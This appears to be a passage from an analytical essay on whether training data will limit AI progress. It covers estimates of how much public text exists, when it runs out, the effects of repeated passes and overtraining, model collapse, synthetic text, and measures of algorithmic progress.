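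Forethought responds that AI systems could match human researchers overall while learning much less efficiently, because they would be faster and more numerous and would rely on constant checking and long reasoning where data was scarce. But the paradigm tax falls on these same systems. The essay predicts that they will become less able when they change the field, yet relies on them to find the better learning methods that would solve this problem. They may well succeed, since developers can work on training algorithms, synthetic data and learning within a single long session. But the argument holds only if they succeed before their old knowledge becomes outdated.

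Forethought argues that learning algorithms transfer to new tasks better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero, the DeepMind algorithm that learned chess by playing against itself, also learned Go. Similarly, an efficient learning algorithm that AI systems discover through digital tasks should work for jobs outside AI research, and would need far less data for each. Forethought calculates that a thousand people recording their work for four months would supply about 300 years of experience in a job. But companies might not be willing to sell such records.

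Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), doubts that efficiency is the real obstacle. He argues that nobody gets good at solving problems without a source of them, and that the only source is slow contact with the real world. Much of the relevant data doesn't exist yet, because it is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, the first months of recordings wouldn't be enough and the first attempt to use them would fail. He expects obstacles like these to lengthen an AI takeoff by several years.

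Davidson and Reed agree that AI will need new learning methods, but disagree about how soon those methods will arrive and how much real-world data they will still require. One test would be to count how many examples successive models need to learn a skill that is missing from their pretraining text. A steep fall in that number would support Davidson. If it barely changes while capability keeps rising, progress still depends on more data, and a shortage of the right data could slow it.

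## Estimates of how much human text exists and when it runs out

Much of the data that Reed has in mind doesn't exist yet, but public text does, so researchers can try to estimate how much there is. In 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist compared the supply of high-quality text with the amounts needed under the Chinchilla law, and concluded that there was only enough for a model about 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. Later that year Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), a team at Epoch AI, estimated when the text would run out in *Will we run out of data?* Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) then revised the paper under the same title. The figure of 300 trillion tokens in the worked example on the Chinchilla law comes from the revised version.

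Villalobos and colleagues use "running out" to mean the point at which the largest training set is as big as the whole usable stock of public human-written text. After that, training sets can't keep growing as they did before. Training doesn't use the text up, and any number of developers can train on the same page.

### Counting the web

Nobody has a list of all web pages, so the team started with the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list. They took RefinedWeb, a large sample of cleaned web pages, and measured what share of its pages contain certain words. Then they looked up how many results Google reports for each word. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages.

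Any single word gives a noisy estimate, so the team used 100 words, from common to rare. The median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, has about 75 billion unique addresses. The estimate for the indexed web is 510 trillion tokens (range 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion), or about 2,000 tokens a page.

The method has weak points. Google's programming interface, which the team used, reports about twice as many results as its ordinary search page for the same words. The sample may also contain too much English. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, but one estimate for the whole web is 20%, and correcting for this could make the estimated index up to 2.25 times larger. Both errors would fit within the wide published range.

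Villalobos and colleagues assumed that only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on. Models can keep learning from text they have already seen, so the researchers also estimated that repeated passes multiply the effective stock by three to five, though Epoch AI's own summary says two to five. Keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens leaves about 100 trillion, and three passes over those make about 300 trillion. The published 90% interval is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

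The estimate of 300 trillion tokens counts the same text several times, and the number of unique tokens is closer to 100 trillion. In the published Chinchilla formula, the data term, which is the part of a model's loss that shrinks with more training data, is about 0.049 at 100 trillion tokens and 0.036 at 300 trillion. A developer who trained on the whole stock would get a value between the two. The exact value depends on how much a model learns from repeated passes over the same text, which only training experiments can measure.

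New writing does little to delay the point at which text runs out. The size of Google's index has fluctuated over the past decade without a clear trend, although the number of internet users has kept rising. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that old pages may vanish about as fast as new ones appear (studies find that 2% to 16% of links break each year), that Google may cap the size of its index, or that their methods miss growth outside the West. They estimate that usable text grows by less than 10% a year, according to a December 2024 feature in Nature. More websites are also blocking AI companies' crawlers, which reduces the text developers can collect.

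### Reproducing the run-out date

The team projected demand in two ways. The first extends the past growth of training sets, which the revised paper estimates at 2.4 times a year. The second starts from a forecast of training compute and assumes that developers divide it between model size and data in the Chinchilla proportions, so the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute. By this method, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which the team expected someone to reach in 2028. Combining the two methods gave a median run-out date of 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

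The simpler projection is easy to check. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 after training it on about 15 trillion tokens. Multiplying by 2.4 each year gives 36 trillion in April 2025, 86 trillion in 2026, 207 trillion in 2027 and 498 trillion in 2028. The line crosses 300 trillion in autumn 2027. More exactly, the wait in years is

t = ln(S / 15 trillion) / ln(g)

where S is the stock and g the yearly growth factor. With S at 300 trillion and g at 2.4, t is 3.0 / 0.875, or about 3.4 years. If the stock itself grows by 10% a year, the crossing moves to early 2028, which is the published median.

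The same sum shows how far the date moves when the inputs change:

| Yearly growth of training sets | Stock of 100 trillion | Stock of 300 trillion | Stock of 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times (the 2022 paper's rate) | late 2027 | end of 2029 | early 2032 |
| 2.4 times (the 2024 paper's rate) | mid-2026 | autumn 2027 | early 2029 |
| 3.7 times (Epoch AI's table of models) | autumn 2025 | summer 2026 | mid-2027 |

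If training datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, a tenfold error in the estimated stock of text moves the date it runs out by only 2.6 years. Villalobos made the same point to Nature, saying that ten times more data "only buys you around three years of scaling". An error in the growth rate matters about as much, and future growth is more uncertain than a single figure can show. The estimate of 3.7-fold a year comes from Epoch AI's table of language models, which goes back to 2010 and includes many tiny early ones. Datasets for large recent models have grown more slowly. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 370 billion tokens in 2020 and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025, a rise of about 2.5-fold a year.

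If the 100 trillion in the first column is roughly the amount of unique text, then at the 2.4 rate the largest developers would run out of new public text around the middle of 2026. From then until autumn 2027, they would be training only on text they had already used.

### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

The 2022 paper estimated a much smaller stock, that of high-quality text, which it defined as text that had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review, editing or readers' votes. It found that about half of each of three training sets of the time was scraped web content and most of the rest was books, scientific papers, news and code. It then estimated the size of the sources that could be counted: 10 to 30 million digital books at 100,000 words each, up to 170 million papers at 6,000 words each, and the public code on GitHub. Assuming that these would make up 30% to 50% of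 an ideal training set, it scaled up to a total of 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens.

Training sets were growing so fast that the median projected date for running out of high-quality text was mid-2024, with a 90% interval from mid-2023 to late 2025. For text of any quality, the median was 2032 or 2040, depending on the projection method.

The estimated stock of text rose from about 10 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion because of two findings. First, web text can outperform books and papers as training data if developers filter it carefully. There is far more web text, so this raised the estimate of good text about fivefold. Second, models can train on the same text several times without much harm, which raised the estimate by a further factor of two to five.

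A thirtyfold increase in the estimated stock of human text delayed the projected date of running out by four years. The delay would have been more than six years at the 2022 paper's slower rate of growth in demand, but the estimate of demand had also risen by 2024.

I put more weight on the direction of this revision than on the new date. Both findings came from researchers learning how to use text that already existed, and better filters or training methods could enlarge the effective stock again. Later revisions could also shrink it, for instance if repeated passes over the same text turn out to be worth less to very large models.

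### Overtraining

Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. Developers also have to pay for running the model, and the cost of each token it produces rises with the number of parameters. It can therefore make sense to train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, which is called overtraining. (The word doesn't mean that the training damaged the model.)

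Meta, for example, trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, about 11 times the Chinchilla ratio. With the same compute, it could have trained a model of about 229 billion parameters on 4.6 trillion tokens, less than a third as much text, and expected a slightly lower loss. But that model would have cost more than three times as much to run.

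Villalobos and colleagues built a small economic model to estimate how many training tokens per parameter would be most profitable. In it, a company divides its compute between training a model and serving it to customers, who want more of it when it is better or cheaper. The most profitable ratio was close to Chinchilla's, about 5 times it, or about 100 times it, depending on how strongly they assumed customers react to quality and price. They chose plausible values for these reactions and did not measure them, so the range shows what could be profitable but is weak evidence of what companies will do.

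Overtraining, or using more tokens per parameter, brings forward the date when text runs out. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so raising the ratio of tokens to parameters by a factor of k at fixed compute multiplies the tokens by the square root of k. Raising the ratio fivefold takes 2.2 times as much text, which brings the date forward by about 11 months if the text used in training grows 2.4-fold a year. Raising it a hundredfold takes ten times as much text and brings the date forward by 2.6 years. These shifts match the published dates of 2028 without overtraining, 2027 with fivefold overtraining and 2025 with hundredfold overtraining.

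Overtraining brings forward the date when text runs out only once, because training sets then keep growing with compute as before. The projection from Llama 3 already starts from an overtrained model, so subtracting the extra months from it would count overtraining twice.

The rate of 2.4 times a year looks high for the future, because part of that growth came from training on more tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had about 2 tokens per parameter, and the largest Llama 3.1 model, from July 2024, had about 40. The number of tokens rose 43-fold between the two, with a factor of about 10 from more compute and about 4 from the higher ratio. If the ratio had stayed fixed, training sets would have grown by only 1.7 times a year. At that rate, shown in the top row of the table, 300 trillion tokens last until the end of 2029. The 2.4 rate will therefore continue only if developers keep raising the ratio,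 or if compute grows faster than it did in those years.

### After the crossing

Once the text runs out, developers can still enlarge the model, which is called undertraining. Villalobos and colleagues modelled this with a fixed stock of 300 trillion tokens and constants from Besiroglu and colleagues. They estimated that undertraining could provide the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling, but would need two to three orders of magnitude more compute. They thought this could sustain progress, at a falling rate, for three to six more years before a plateau.

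The plateau comes from the data term, which a larger model can't shrink. When a developer splits compute optimally between model size and data, the size term makes up about 45% of the avoidable loss (0.28 / 0.62 with the printed constants). Ordinary scaling takes about 50 times the compute to cut the avoidable loss by that much, so on these constants undertraining could never help more than a 50-fold increase in compute would. The undertrained models would also be very expensive to run.

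The team that estimated the run-out dates did not treat them as dates for a slowdown. *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), its summary of the first version, put the chance that a lack of training data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at about 20%, the average of a poll of Epoch AI staff. In its 2024 summary, the team says that developers will need new techniques to keep up progress beyond 2030, and that it expects them to succeed because so much money will go into the search.

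### Private text, images and video

The estimates so far leave out text that isn't public and everything that isn't text. Villalobos and colleagues made rough estimates for the largest sources, all before any adjustment for quality:

| Source | Method | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Closed platforms such as Facebook | Text on four platforms, each divided by its share of web traffic | about 760 trillion |
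| Meta's messaging apps | 100 billion messages a day at 4.5 tokens each | 165 trillion a year, over 1,000 trillion in all |
| Email | 300 billion a day, a tenth of them unique, at 50 words each | about 625 trillion |
| Images | A couple of trillion photos a year for ten years, at 30 tokens each | a few hundred trillion |
| Video | Ten years of YouTube at 30 tokens a second, divided by its 7% share of traffic | about 1,000 trillion |

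The figures are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. The estimate for closed platforms averages four results that range from 140 trillion tokens, scaled up from Reddit, to 3,000 trillion, scaled up from Facebook. Some of the calculations also contain errors. A WhatsApp message averages 5.66 words, which at 0.8 words per token is about 7 tokens, not 4.5. A trillion seconds of YouTube video a year for ten years, at 30 tokens a second, comes to 300 trillion tokens, not the paper's 100 trillion. Correcting this puts the total for video above 4,000 trillion. But 30 tokens a second is too high if most of what a language model can learn from a video is in the speech, which carries at most 4 or 5 tokens a second.

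None of this changes the date much, because demand grows so quickly. Tripling the stock delays the date by about 15 months. Villalobos told Nature that proprietary text probably adds another 1,000 trillion tokens, which would last a single developer about a year and a half. No developer can get all of it, because it belongs to competing companies and using private messages would raise serious legal problems.

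By these estimates, Facebook's posts and comments alone come to about 100 trillion tokens, several times the size of any training set Meta has reported. But the average comment is only 26 tokens long, and the token count doesn't measure how much a model would learn from this text.

A broader estimate from Epoch AI includes images, video and audio, and adjusts for quality, repetition and availability. It ranges from 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion effective tokens by 2030. If training sets grow 2.4 times a year from the size of Llama 3's, they would reach the bottom of that range in early 2028 and the top in mid-2032.

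Video is also the one source that people could expand enormously. Manufacturers made about 7 billion camera sensors in 2020, and if all of them recorded for a year they would produce about a thousand times the video now on the web. It is unclear how much training on video would improve a model's writing, reasoning or code. Astronomy and genomics produce even more data, but it is noisy and repetitive, and Villalobos told Nature that he wasn't very hopeful about it.

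### What developers have disclosed since

The period in which Villalobos and colleagues projected that text would run out began this year, so in principle it should be possible to see whether training sets are close to the limit. Epoch AI's table lists training set sizes for several models released after Llama 3. The last column shows the size expected for the same date at the 2.4 growth rate.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training set (trillion tokens) | Projected from Llama 3 |
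|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 16 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 15 | 27 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 30 | 35 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 | 37 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 16 | 44 |
| GLM 4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 23 | 47 |

Qwen3 is almost exactly on the line, and the later models are well below it. This could be an early sign of scarcity, but it could also reflect limited compute, since a developer with less compute has less use for more text. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with less than a tenth of the compute that Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B a year earlier. Llama 4 also learned from images, so its 30 trillion tokens may not all be text.

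One entry in the table is far above the line, at 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The table lists 23 trillion for a smaller model OpenAI released the same day. The training compute listed for the two models differs by a similar factor, so Epoch AI may have calculated the token counts from the compute. If it did, the 150 trillion could include repeated passes and text written by other models, and I wouldn't treat it as evidence that OpenAI had collected that much human writing.

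The table ends in August 2025 and has almost no entries for the most capable models. It lists no Claude or Gemini models, and the only OpenAI models it lists after GPT-4 are the two gpt-oss models. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI and Google didn't report the size of the training sets for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The table still gives a figure of 4.9 trillion for GPT-4, so at least some entries are outside estimates, but it doesn't mark which ones.

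If training sets keep growing 2.4 times a year, the largest in October 2026 would hold about 130 trillion tokens. That is more than the rough figure for unique public text and less than half of the effective stock. It is not publicly known whether any developer has trained on that much. OpenAI told Nature that it combines public data with non-public data from partners, synthetic data and material from its own AI trainers, so judging how close it is to the limit would require the share of each as well as the total.

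## Training experiments with a fixed supply of text

The estimates of when training text will run out depend on how much a model gains from text it has already trained on. Researchers measure this by training on a fixed amount of unique text with increasing amounts of compute and checking the loss on text kept out of training. One pass over the whole training set is called an epoch.

### Several passes over the same text

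Before 2023 most developers trained large language models on a single pass over the text, called an epoch, and some researchers advised against reusing text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues tested repetition by training more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. Their largest comparison was between two models with 8.7 billion parameters, one trained on a single pass over 178 billion tokens and the other on four passes over a quarter of those tokens, which takes the same compute. The four-pass model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

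The team then fitted a formula for the fresh text that repeated text can replace:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

- D′ is the effective data, the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss in one pass.
- U is the number of unique tokens.
- R is the number of repeats after the first pass, so four epochs means R = 3.
- R* is a fitted constant that sets how fast repeats lose value.

In the formula, each repeat is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before. The fit gave an R* of about 15.4, or a drop of about 6% per repeat. D′ then replaces D in the Chinchilla law. The modified law also discounts parameters beyond the number that suits the text.

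Under the study's formula, four passes over a corpus of one billion tokens are equivalent to one pass over about 3.7 billion tokens of fresh text. The first pass counts as one billion tokens, and the three repeats add 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)) = 2.73 billion. With the study's constants, the data term in the loss falls from 1.00 after one pass to 0.63 after four, and four billion fresh tokens would have brought it to 0.61.

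The constant is much less certain than this suggests. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, fitted a version of the formula to about 500 newer runs on the same kind of web text and got 4.4. They also tried sparse training, which holds a share of the parameters at zero and keeps changing which ones, so no single set receives every update. With half the parameters at zero, the constant rose to 6.9. The table applies each constant to the billion-token corpus and gives the fresh text replaced, in billions of tokens.

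| Passes | R* = 15.4 | R* = 4.4 | R* = 6.9 (half the parameters at zero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Upper limit | 16.4 | 5.4 | 7.9 |

The choice of constant hardly matters for two passes through the text, but at sixteen passes the resulting estimates differ by a factor of two. The factor of three to five that Villalobos and colleagues allowed for repetition therefore looks reasonable, though with the lower constant a developer would need about twelve passes to reach a factor of five.

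Other kinds of text can also add to a limited supply. The 2023 team replaced up to half of the training text with Python code and found no drop in performance on 19 language tasks. They suggested doubling the data with code and then training on all of it four times, which would give eight times as many training tokens with little loss in quality.

### Overfitting and how to prevent it

The effective-data formula can't describe a run that gets worse with more passes. Many of the 2023 runs did get worse because the network overfitted, matching its training text so closely that it predicted new text less accurately. The team left most of those runs out when fitting the formula and expected better training settings to prevent overfitting.

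In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute. With the usual settings, too many passes over the text raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The main remedy was stronger weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and makes it harder for the model to memorise individual passages. The best value for the largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. When they tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes together, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, up to 140 times the size that Chinchilla's ratio gives for that much text.

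The best loss with the usual settings was 3.75. Strong weight decay brought it towards 3.43, the fitted limit for an infinitely large model. Ensembling, which averages the predictions of many separately trained models, lowered the limit to 3.17. The usual settings would need 2.29 times as much text to reach 3.43 and 5.17 times as much to reach 3.17. The results for models that the team actually trained are more informative, since infinitely large models can't be trained. The usual settings would need 2.09 times as much text to match a single trained model and 3.75 times as much to match an ensemble of five.

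A 1.4-billion-parameter model making eight passes over 200 million tokens takes about 1,100 times as much compute to train as a Chinchilla-sized model making one pass, and training an ensemble multiplies that again. Running the result can take much less compute, though, because a single model can keep most of the ensemble's gain. The team trained one 300-million-parameter model on text from an eight-model ensemble, mixed with the original text, and it kept 83% of the gain.

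They also trained an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on mathematical text. An ensemble that used 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three maths tests, while a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The team reports this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. However, the single model used the original training settings, and changing the batch size (the amount of text per training step) alone had raised the 4-billion-token score from 30.6% to 34.5%. Some of the saving may therefore come from better settings, which could have helped the larger run too.

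Poorly tuned comparisons have misled other research on scarce text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compared ordinary language models with diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, and found that diffusion models got more out of repeated text. Xu and colleagues reproduced the result with 100 million unique tokens and a 257-million-parameter model. With the usual weight decay, the loss was 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary model. With strong weight decay, it was 3.48 for the diffusion model and 3.42 for the ordinary model. The two were then roughly level, because the diffusion figure is an upper bound on that model's true loss.

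Hiding tokens still helped when Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models to predict the next token in two versions of each passage, one intact and one with random tokens masked. Adding this to strong weight decay lowered the loss at every size they tried, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The reduction grew from about 0.006 for the smallest model to about 0.03 for the two largest, and the method also worked on computer code. They estimate that it helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

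The evidence that masking improves skills is weaker. The largest gain was ten points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, but the unmasked model had scored 45%, which is worse than guessing. Most of the other changes were small.

### Why a shortage costs larger models more

The additive Chinchilla law implies that a given shortage of text raises every model's loss by the same amount. Xu and colleagues tested this by training models of five sizes on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million unique tokens, and found that having less text raised the loss more for larger models. A small model can't learn everything in even a modest corpus, so more text helps it little, while a large model is limited by the amount of text.

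They proposed a different formula, which they call SoftQ:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

N is the number of parameters, U is the number of unique tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. ρ sets how sharply the limiting factor changes from the model's size to its text. The bracket closely resembles the CES function from the discussion of theory, in the case where a scarce input sets a limit. If U stays fixed, the loss can't fall below a certain value however large N becomes.

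To test SoftQ, the team fitted it to the runs with up to 300 million tokens and predicted the results at 400 million. Its typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla law and 0.033 for the 2023 effective-data law. SoftQ also gave the best fit to Kim and colleagues' published runs.

This success doesn't extend to much larger amounts of text. For an infinitely large model, the fitted loss is 0.306 + 2.249/U^0.125, with U in billions of tokens, so the loss would fall to 0.306 with unlimited text. Kim and colleagues estimate that this minimum is between 1.89 and 1.96. Both teams used small samples of similar web text, which evidently aren't enough to determine the minimum.

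More runs of the same kind may not help. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows that the fit can barely separate the effects of model size and data if their exponents are nearly equal and all the runs have the same ratio of tokens to parameters. The effective-data law has this problem too, except where the runs repeat their text.

### How many passes to make

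A developer with a fixed corpus and growing compute can use the extra compute for more passes over the text, a larger model, or both. The 2023 study recommended increasing both, with passes growing slightly faster. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, reached a different conclusion after training hundreds of models on between 50 million and 6 billion unique tokens. They predicted each model's loss as if repeated tokens were fresh, then measured how far the actual loss exceeded the prediction. The excess grew faster than the number of repeats and was larger for larger models and smaller corpora.

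Their simplest law therefore adds a penalty to the Chinchilla formula:

penalty = P × R × N/U

P is a fitted constant, and R, N and U mean the same as before. Repeated text still counts towards the data term, but each repeat also adds to the penalty. In the full version of the law, beyond a certain compute budget, further repeats do more harm than good, and the developer should train a larger model for fewer passes.

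The team tested this by training the model that each law predicts will be best for a given budget. The table shows the results for 500 million unique tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Law | Choice at 2 × 10^19 FLOP | Perplexity at 10^19 FLOP | Perplexity at 2 × 10^19 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million parameters, 10 passes | 18.95 | 20.44 |
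| 2023 effective-data law | 950 million parameters, 7 passes | 18.65 | 19.34 |
| Law with the penalty | 2.2 billion parameters, 3 passes | 18.48 | 17.73 |

Developers who followed either of the older laws would have doubled their compute and got a worse model. Lovelace and colleagues also found that strong weight decay cut the penalty by about 70%, which supports Kim and colleagues' main result.

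Part of the disagreement comes from what each study holds constant. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (29 September 2026), Chai and Xiong measured the value of repeated text by comparing it with real runs on fresh text, rather than inferring it from a fitted law. The second pass was worth between 87% and 102% as much as fresh text. Later passes were worth less, especially for large models. Four passes over one billion unique tokens were worth about 3.4 billion fresh tokens for a model with 59 million parameters, but only 2.8 billion for one with a billion parameters. The 2023 constant gives 3.7 billion for both.

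The extra loss from repetition depended almost entirely on R × N/U, the same quantity as in Lovelace and colleagues' penalty. This quantity rises if the model grows while the corpus stays fixed, and the best number of passes then fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model. If the corpus grows with the model, the best number hardly changes. Studies that seemed to disagree about larger models had often held different things fixed.

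The order of the text also matters. Replaying each part of the corpus several times in a row, instead of spreading the repeats across training, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

Chai and Xiong's results still conflict with those of Kim and colleagues. For a corpus of 500 million tokens, Chai and Xiong's fit suggests that the loss stops improving at about 164 million parameters and five passes through the text, and that any further compute makes the model worse. Kim and colleagues had less than half as much text, and their models were still improving at 1.4 billion parameters. This is probably because Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, while Kim and colleagues retuned weight decay for each model size. If so, the point at which more compute stops helping depends on the recipe as well as the corpus, and better recipes could raise it further.

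### Model collapse

Developers could also add text written by models. The best-known objection is model collapse, in which models trained on such text get steadily worse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed this by training successive models on earlier models' output. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), rare events disappeared first, and eventually the output no longer reflected the variety of the original text.

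Sampling alone can cause the first stage. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence in a million, and a model has learned that frequency perfectly. If the model writes a million sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. In that case, the next model has nothing to learn the fact from, and neither do its successors, unless somebody adds the original text back.

Keeping the original text in the training data makes a large difference. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) analyses a simple statistical model of language in which training on synthetic text alone always leads to collapse. If real text is included, the outcome depends on the proportions. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) tested two ways of training successive generations on model output, using language models with 9 million and 125 million parameters. The models kept getting worse when each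 generation's output replaced the previous data, but the error stayed bounded when the output was added to all the earlier data. Adding is closer to what developers do, since old web archives remain available as new pages appear.

That experiment has weaknesses. Its "real" data was TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by a language model. Kim and colleagues also point out that the comparisons didn't match the two versions for compute or data. And a bounded error only means the models don't keep getting worse, whereas a developer short of text needs them to get better.

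Other results are more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that a synthetic share as small as 0.1% can stop further data from improving a model. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) pretrained models on mixtures of human and synthetic text and found that performance fell as the synthetic share rose. They got better results by editing individual tokens in human text. Some of these results don't contradict each other, because researchers use "collapse" for different failures, including endless deterioration and a lack of further improvement.

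The infinite-compute experiments provide the cleanest evidence that model-written text can help. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on their 200 million tokens, had it write more text, and trained a new model of the same size on the mixture. The new model's loss was far lower than the first model's, and about equal to the 3.43 limit for a single model of any size. The process used no outside text, so the gain came from using the original text better.

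Developers will have to deal with model-written text even if they don't generate any themselves. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites a projection that up to 74% of newly indexed web pages may contain text that AI has written or altered, and reports that AI text became about four times as common among top search results between 2023 and 2025. This lowers the value of new web pages more than that of older ones, which developers can still get from earlier crawls.

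### Rewritten and generated text

In most of the recent work, language models rewrite human documents. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to rephrase web pages in a cleaner style, turn them into questions and answers, and write new textbooks on topics taken from the web.

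When the data budget was large, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone gave no such advantage, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. Some of the textbook mixtures behaved as theories of collapse predict. Synthetic text also tended to help larger models less. The team's web text was unfiltered, so some of the benefit of rephrasing may come from cleaning up bad pages, which a developer could also do with a good filter.

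In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Kim, Kotha and colleagues tested how well rewritten text can replace real text. They kept the limit of 200 million real tokens and had Llama 3.1 8B write 32 versions of each document. Mixing these into the training data worked as well as having 1.48 times as much real text. Joining all the versions of a document into one long document raised the figure to 1.64. The best method, which split each document into pieces and inserted model-written reasoning that led from one piece to the next, reached 1.80.

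The 32 rewritten versions came to about 3.7 billion tokens and helped as much as roughly 96 million extra real tokens would have, or about 39 synthetic tokens for each real one. More versions would probably not have added much, since the gain from simple rephrasing had levelled off.

Llama 3.1 8B had also trained on trillions of tokens, so its rewrites could have added knowledge from text outside the 200 million. A developer who had used up the public web would have no such source. The team argues that this transfer doesn't explain all of the gain, partly because more capable models benefited more from the synthetic text. It couldn't test this directly because it wasn't feasible to train a good enough generator from scratch on so little text.

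Synthetic text has already reached commercial training runs. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from a company with its own data-curation platform, reports that models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters trained on its rewritten text scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher than models trained on a rival synthetic dataset. The company also used this rewriting method in its work on a 7-trillion-token training set for Arcee AI's AFM4.5B model. This shows that rewriting is practical at a large scale, but not how much it helped, because the company applied its other curation methods to the same data.

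### From small models to frontier models

No model in these controlled comparisons had more than 9 billion parameters, and the largest training sets had about 200 billion unique tokens, compared with 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3. Many of the most encouraging results come from training sets of only a few hundred million tokens.

The small experiments also involve a much more severe shortage of text than large developers face. Kim and colleagues' 300-million-parameter models had less than one unique token per parameter, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had about 40. By Chai and Xiong's formula, if Meta had trained that model with four passes over its 16 trillion tokens, the loss would have been about 0.001 bits per byte higher than with 64 trillion fresh tokens, a difference smaller than they could reliably measure. If the formula holds at that size, a few passes over existing text would be almost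 as good for frontier developers as training on fresh text. But the formula is based on models with at most 361 million parameters, about a thousand times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B.

Heavier reuse of text would become practical only slowly. Kim and colleagues say that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows by 3%. At that rate, a developer starting from Chinchilla's balance would need about five years to reach the 1,100-fold increase in compute in their single-model example. If training sets would otherwise grow 2.4-fold a year, even a fivefold gain in the value of the text would make up for less than two years of that growth.

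## Experiments that separate better data from better model design

Developers can stretch a fixed supply of text by repeating and rewriting it, and they have also become better at choosing which parts of the web to train on. Forecasters usually count the gains from better selection as "algorithmic progress", together with gains from better network designs. The gains from selection may run out sooner, because a fixed stock of web pages contains only so much good text, while researchers can keep looking for better designs indefinitely. If most past gains came from selection, progress could slow.

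Measures of software progress mix the effects of better data and better model design because AI researchers attribute to algorithms any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to the way economists estimate productivity, as the growth that extra labour and capital don't explain.

### How fast software improves

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected over 200 language model results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, Wikitext and Penn Treebank. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, which people usually round to three.

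*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. It estimates the effect of extra compute from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family differ in size but share their data and methods. On average, each 2.7-fold increase in compute (a factor of e) added 0.168 points. Frontier models also gained 0.297 points a year that compute didn't explain, which implies that better software reduced the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. This estimate depends heavily on which Llama family is used to measure the effect of compute, with Llama 2 implying a factor of 4 a year and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20.

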